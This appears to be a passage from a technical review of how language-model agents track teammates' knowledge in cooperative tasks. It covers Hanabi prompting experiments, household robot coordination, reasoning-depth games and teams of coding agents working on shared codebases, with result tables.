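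The engine's lists are common information, so every player gets the same ones. When each player writes its own notes, two players can record different things about a third player's cards. Code that applies the rules avoids this problem, so there is little reason to have a model apply them. However, the lists are only a grounded belief, so under every prompt the model still has to infer what a teammate means by choosing a particular hint.

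### When the supplied belief doesn't help

A model may also use a correct belief poorly. Ramesh and colleagues tested several prompts, running Grok-3-mini ten times with each on the same five-player deal. They started from the prompt of SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that also supplies the engine's lists.

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench prompt, with the lists | 14.5 |
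| SPIN-Bench prompt, without the lists | 15.4 |
| Engine prompt | 16.1 |

Removing the lists raised the score by 0.9 points. The engine prompt restored them and scored higher still, but it also added strategy advice, the starting card counts, a notice of the final round and the request for probabilities, so it is unclear which change helped. Ten runs of one deal are also a small sample, and a single game with a score of 3 lowered the minimal prompt's average by a full point.

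Over all the deals, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally did better with the engine prompt than with the minimal one. The gain averaged 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, but only 0.6 for o4-mini. Most non-reasoning models did worse with the engine prompt. Scores fell by 2.4 points for the GPT-4.1 family and 4.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models could follow simple rules but became confused when the instructions called for probabilities.

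In one example, the small model Qwen3-4B did not use a belief supplied in its prompt. At the start of a two-player game, the prompt stated that the partner had received no hints and that each of the partner's cards could be anything. But the model reasoned that the partner already knew about the yellow 1 "from their own hand". It judged every hint redundant and pointed out the partner's 3s, which were useless at that stage. After training on games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the model pointed out the 1s when given the same position, and the partner played one.

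Ramesh and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on ratings of its moves. Its score rose by 7.5 points with the engine prompt and 6.6 with the notes prompt. Rewarding good moves, without rewarding accurate notes, was enough to improve play that depended on the notes, as it was for recurrent networks.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, well below trained Hanabi agents. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life. Scores also depend heavily on the test. SPIN-Bench reported 6 points for DeepSeek R1 in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model with a simple prompt.

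### Playing with a different model

To test cross-play, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-mini, with each agent keeping its own notes. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, and in five-player games the single Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. By contrast, separately trained Simplified Action Decoder agents lose most of their score when paired with one another.

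A likely reason is that both models interpreted hints in their ordinary sense and had the same instructions, so they had few private conventions that could conflict. Low scores may also contribute, since a team that scores 11 gains little from conventions and can lose little when they conflict. The test covers only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues combined several copies of a model with different jobs, one of which was to infer teammates' intentions from their past moves. This was risky in two-player games, where one run reached 23 points but a few others ended below 10. They removed the copy that inferred intentions from the two-player version.

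### Letting the belief limit the choice of action

If models misuse a belief in the prompt, the designer can have a program act on it instead. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, tested this in Hanabi with a belief graph, which records what each player knows and what each player thinks the others know. The program either added the graph to the prompt as text, used it to rank three candidate moves from which the model had to choose, or offered the ranked moves as advice that the model could ignore.

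Only one of the six test positions depended on the graph: a finesse, in which the model had to hold back a hinted card until a teammate had played a lower one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite chose correctly in 80% of trials with the graph in the prompt, 10% without it, and about 4% with a false graph. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly only about 20% of the time whatever the graph contained, but it was always correct when it had to choose from the ranked list.

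That last result is due more to the program than to the model. The program had already evaluated the moves and put the right one first, so the model only had to accept it. When the list didn't rank the moves by the belief, the model never gave the right answer in the finesse.

Optional advice could lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in all 20 trials with no list and in all 20 with a compulsory one, but in only 10% of trials when it could override the list. In its written reasoning, the model interpreted the hint as a direct instruction to play. In a separate ten-trial test on the same position, it chose correctly 60% of the time without the graph. The gap between the two baselines, 100% and 60%, suggests that small changes in the set-up can change these results considerably.

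In full games, a record of what partners knew gave no benefit:

| Prompt | Games | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| With the full transcript | 12 | 2.8 |
| Without the transcript | 18 | 4.2 |
| Without the transcript, with agreed conventions | 5 | 6.4 |
| The same, with a record of partners' knowledge | 12 | 3.9 |

The last two rows aren't a fair test of the record, because the model configuration and the exact conventions also differed. In a more informative five-player experiment, teams of Gemini Flash averaged 3.3 points with no graph, 1.7 with a graph that included beliefs about beliefs, and 1.9 with a false graph. A correct graph did no better than a false one, so the extra text itself may have been the problem. All these scores are far below those Ramesh and colleagues measured, and each condition had about ten games, so the results are weak evidence about models that play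 competently.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) separates belief tracking from the language model more fully. An external program maintains the belief by Bayes' rule, and the model only picks an action for each belief. This removes arithmetic errors, but the belief is about the state of the world, not about what teammates know.

### Seeing, sharing and predicting in household tasks

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested the other options in a simulated home. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of a language model, do chores such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send messages. The researchers switched three aids on and off:

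- **Partner's state.** When the two are in the same room, each agent learns what the other is visibly doing, such as "walking in hallway 1" or "picking apple 0".
- **Object knowledge.** When they meet, the program merges everything they know about where objects are.
- **Prediction.** Each agent must name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The researchers ran these eight conditions with four models on 1,000 tasks each. The results without prediction are below. Each entry gives wasted effort (unnecessary rearrangements as a share of actions), then the number of simulation steps.

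| Model | Neither aid | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3%, 4,214 | 69.6%, 4,914 | 58.5%, 4,022 | 58.5%, 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4%, 3,056 | 43.0%, 3,041 | 36.5%, 3,425 | 36.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3%, 4,118 | 38.2%, 3,081 | 33.0%, 3,193 | 33.3%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2%, 3,857 | 34.8%, 2,951 | 28.1%, 3,112 | 27.5%, 2,794 |

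Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model. Exchanging object knowledge cut steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in their success rates. It made no real difference to the larger Llama model's speed, and it made the smallest model worse on every measure.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the smallest model couldn't tell where new facts came from. The program adds them to an agent's list without saying who saw what. If a cup is now listed on a different table, the agent can't tell whether its partner moved it or only saw it there, so it may duplicate the work. Labelling each fact with its source would add almost no overhead, but the researchers haven't tested this. In planning terms, a merge gives both agents the same facts, but the list doesn't show the model which ones its partner also has.

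An agent given its partner's state also receives what the partner currently sees, so some of the improvement may come from a wider view of the room.

Asking for predictions made things worse. The table shows the success rate without and with prediction:

| Model | Neither aid | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
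| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Success rates fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each condition once, and each success rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so some individual drops could be noise. The consistency across comparisons is much stronger evidence, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share tasks and models.

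The models predicted their partners' actions poorly. Under partial observability, none correctly named the type of its partner's next action more than about 35% of the time. Scores rose to as much as about 56% when the researchers also accepted the action the partner was already carrying out, but that only requires recognising what is happening. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch the plates may leave them alone, and then nobody fetches them. This explanation fits the finding that wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when agents made predictions, since they got in each other's way less but also finished fewer tasks.

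There are other possible causes. The request for a prediction came with a description of the partner's possible actions, which made the prompt longer. Each reply also had a limit of 250 tokens, so a prediction left less room for the agent to reason about its own move.

Prediction still lowered success in all four comparisons where the two Llama models had a complete view of the house. Full knowledge of the objects shortened tasks by 43%, but at least 86% of the wasted effort remained, so most of the duplication came from poor coordination rather than missing facts.

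The experiment doesn't measure whether tracking a partner's knowledge helps, because the agents predicted actions and the researchers never asked what the partner believed. The prompts also contained no record of what the partner had seen. If the robot moves the plates while the human is in another room, a model that tracks the human's knowledge would expect the human to go to the old place. A model that only extrapolates from the human's last action might get this wrong. The closest evidence comes from Gemini, whose predictions of the partner's action type improved about as much from merging object knowledge as from seeing the partner's state. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that once both agents know the same things, Gemini can predict its partner's actions by predicting what it would do itself.

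Designers could also train agents to make better predictions instead of only prompting for them. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) does this by adding training signals for beliefs about the partner's action and the task.

### How deeply to reason about a partner

Even perfect reasoning about a partner can fail if the partner reasons in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents reason at levels like those of the interactive POMDP. A level-0 agent doesn't model its partner, and an agent at each higher level assumes its partner is one level below it.

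In their simplest game, two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both chose A last time:

- A level-0 agent expects the partner to play A again, so it switches to B.
- A level-1 agent expects the partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- A level-2 agent expects the partner to stay, so it switches to B.

A level-1 agent therefore coordinates with a level-0 or level-2 partner, but two level-1 agents both stay with A forever. Over 15 rounds, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup. Other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, and the researchers stopped each game at 100.

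Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It keeps a weight for each of the three levels, starting at 1, and multiplies a weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, each time that level predicts wrongly. If the partner stays with A in the first round, levels 0 and 2 are wrong, and level 1's share of the total weight rises from 0.33 to 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.58. The agent draws a level according to these shares and responds to the action that level predicts. It earned 70 to 73 points with every fixed-level partner.

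This is an explicit belief about a teammate's policy, like the one that protects an agent from unfamiliar conventions. The score also depends on how the agent uses the weights. Two copies of a variant that always trusts the level with the fewest errors earned 0 points together, because they updated in step and kept making the same choice. With the random draw, two copies earned 68 points.

The result is narrow in scope because both agents see the whole situation, so neither has private information for the other to track. They only have to choose between equally good plans, and a rule agreed in advance, such as "agent 1 plays A", would settle the choice. The effect also weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. Some pairs one level apart then scored lower than pairs on the same level.

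### Checking what a model thinks its teammates know

Few studies ask models directly about their teammates. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did so for every hint in five-player Hanabi games. The player giving the hint wrote its reason for the hint and how it expected the recipient to interpret it, and the recipient wrote its own interpretation. A language model then judged how well these matched. Across 14 models, game score correlated at 0.76 with how well players interpreted hints and at 0.58 with how well they predicted a teammate's interpretation.

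Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you, but 14 models are too few to support this. The 95% interval for the correlation with score runs from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the first skill and from about 0.1 to 0.85 for the second. More capable models also tend to be better at both skills and to score higher, which would produce both correlations even if neither skill affected the score. The best team, DeepSeek R1, scored only 30 on a 100-point scale, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25.

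In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tested two kinds of written belief, separately and together. Three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city and share messages through a common memory. In some versions, each agent writes what it expects the others to do. In others, it writes its beliefs about the city, and a logic program checks them for contradictions. If the check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to three attempts to fix the problem.

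GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version, so the additions could help little. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then coordinated badly, although the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did best when it wrote expectations about others and no beliefs about the city. The logic check prevented some reasoning errors, but it can't catch a belief that is consistent but wrong, such as one that places a teammate in a district it has already left.

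Catching that kind of error requires knowing what the teammate actually believed. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings in which one person searched a building while another gave directions over an audio link, using an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances in six conversations, three language models listed what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do, using only the transcript. Human annotators, who could also watch the video, produced the reference answers. The models handled simple exchanges well but made systematic errors with locations and with the hesitations and corrections of natural speech.

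Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort the errors by type, and a designer could use the same types to score an agent's notes. The most serious errors are false beliefs and contradictions between two people's beliefs, because a teammate who acts on them misunderstands the task. An unsupported belief is one that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out. An omission is usually the mildest error, since it leaves the record incomplete but not wrong.

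### Newer models and teams of coding agents

The models in most of these studies were one to two years old by late 2026, so their scores underestimate what current models can do. The programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Chirra and colleagues averaged over 20 points in two-player Hanabi, more than any model that Ramesh and colleagues tested. Those programs track teammates' knowledge in code, so the model in effect designed the method for computing beliefs.

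The best recent evidence on knowledge within teams comes from software. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests that affect the same program. In contradictory tasks, both agents may rewrite the same line in ways that work alone but fail when combined. For example, one request asks for case-insensitive sorting and the other asks for an option to sort in descending order. In complementary tasks, the two halves have to agree on an interface. The combined code would fail if one agent wrote a function that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary.

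The table shows how often the combined program satisfied both requests, as a percentage. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 85 tasks. The open-weight figures are averages over three models, each run in two agent programs on all 155 tasks.

| Set-up | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
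| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two agents, each told the other exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| The same, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| The same, with messages at agreed checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Messages, and each sees the other's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One after the other, the second starting from the first's code | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

Knowing that it had a teammate did not significantly change Opus 4.8's performance. A message channel helped a little, and a faster version raised the score on contradictory tasks to 32%. The large improvement came when each agent saw its partner's request, which was the private information that mattered most. But seeing the request may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also instructed these agents to solve both problems together, so either one could write a complete solution.

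The agents had a channel they could have used to share the requests themselves. Mediratta and colleagues found that they usually wrote about the right things but often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it. Even two agents that had settled on a correct joint design could produce conflicting edits through trivial differences in quotation marks or import order. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other, the same failure Bolander and colleagues found in lazy agents.

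More information about a partner could also do harm. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work one after the other and let some of them see the history of the earlier agent's edits. With the history, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without it. The history didn't include the purpose of the edits, and transcripts suggest that the second agent compared them with its own request and took them for failed attempts. Without the history, it sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

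*AECP* (2026), a protocol for coding teams, starts from three causes of failure identified in an earlier benchmark, CooperBench. An agent may ignore plans its partner has told it about, fail to make a change it promised while its partner assumes the change is in place, or never share the facts that a joint decision needs. The second cause leaves the partner with a false belief that careful inference would not correct, because the promise was clear. The protocol therefore records commitments and checks each agent's code against them.

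A shared record can also work well over a long task. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents finished the game after exchanging 229 messages. They were told to keep notes in a shared memory but not what to record, and they posted the locations of chests, portals and dangers. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a fault in a crafting tool, and a helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. Because the fix was in code they all used, the agents didn't have to track who had read the warning. The experiment had no comparison team without the shared memory, so it's unclear how much the memory contributed.
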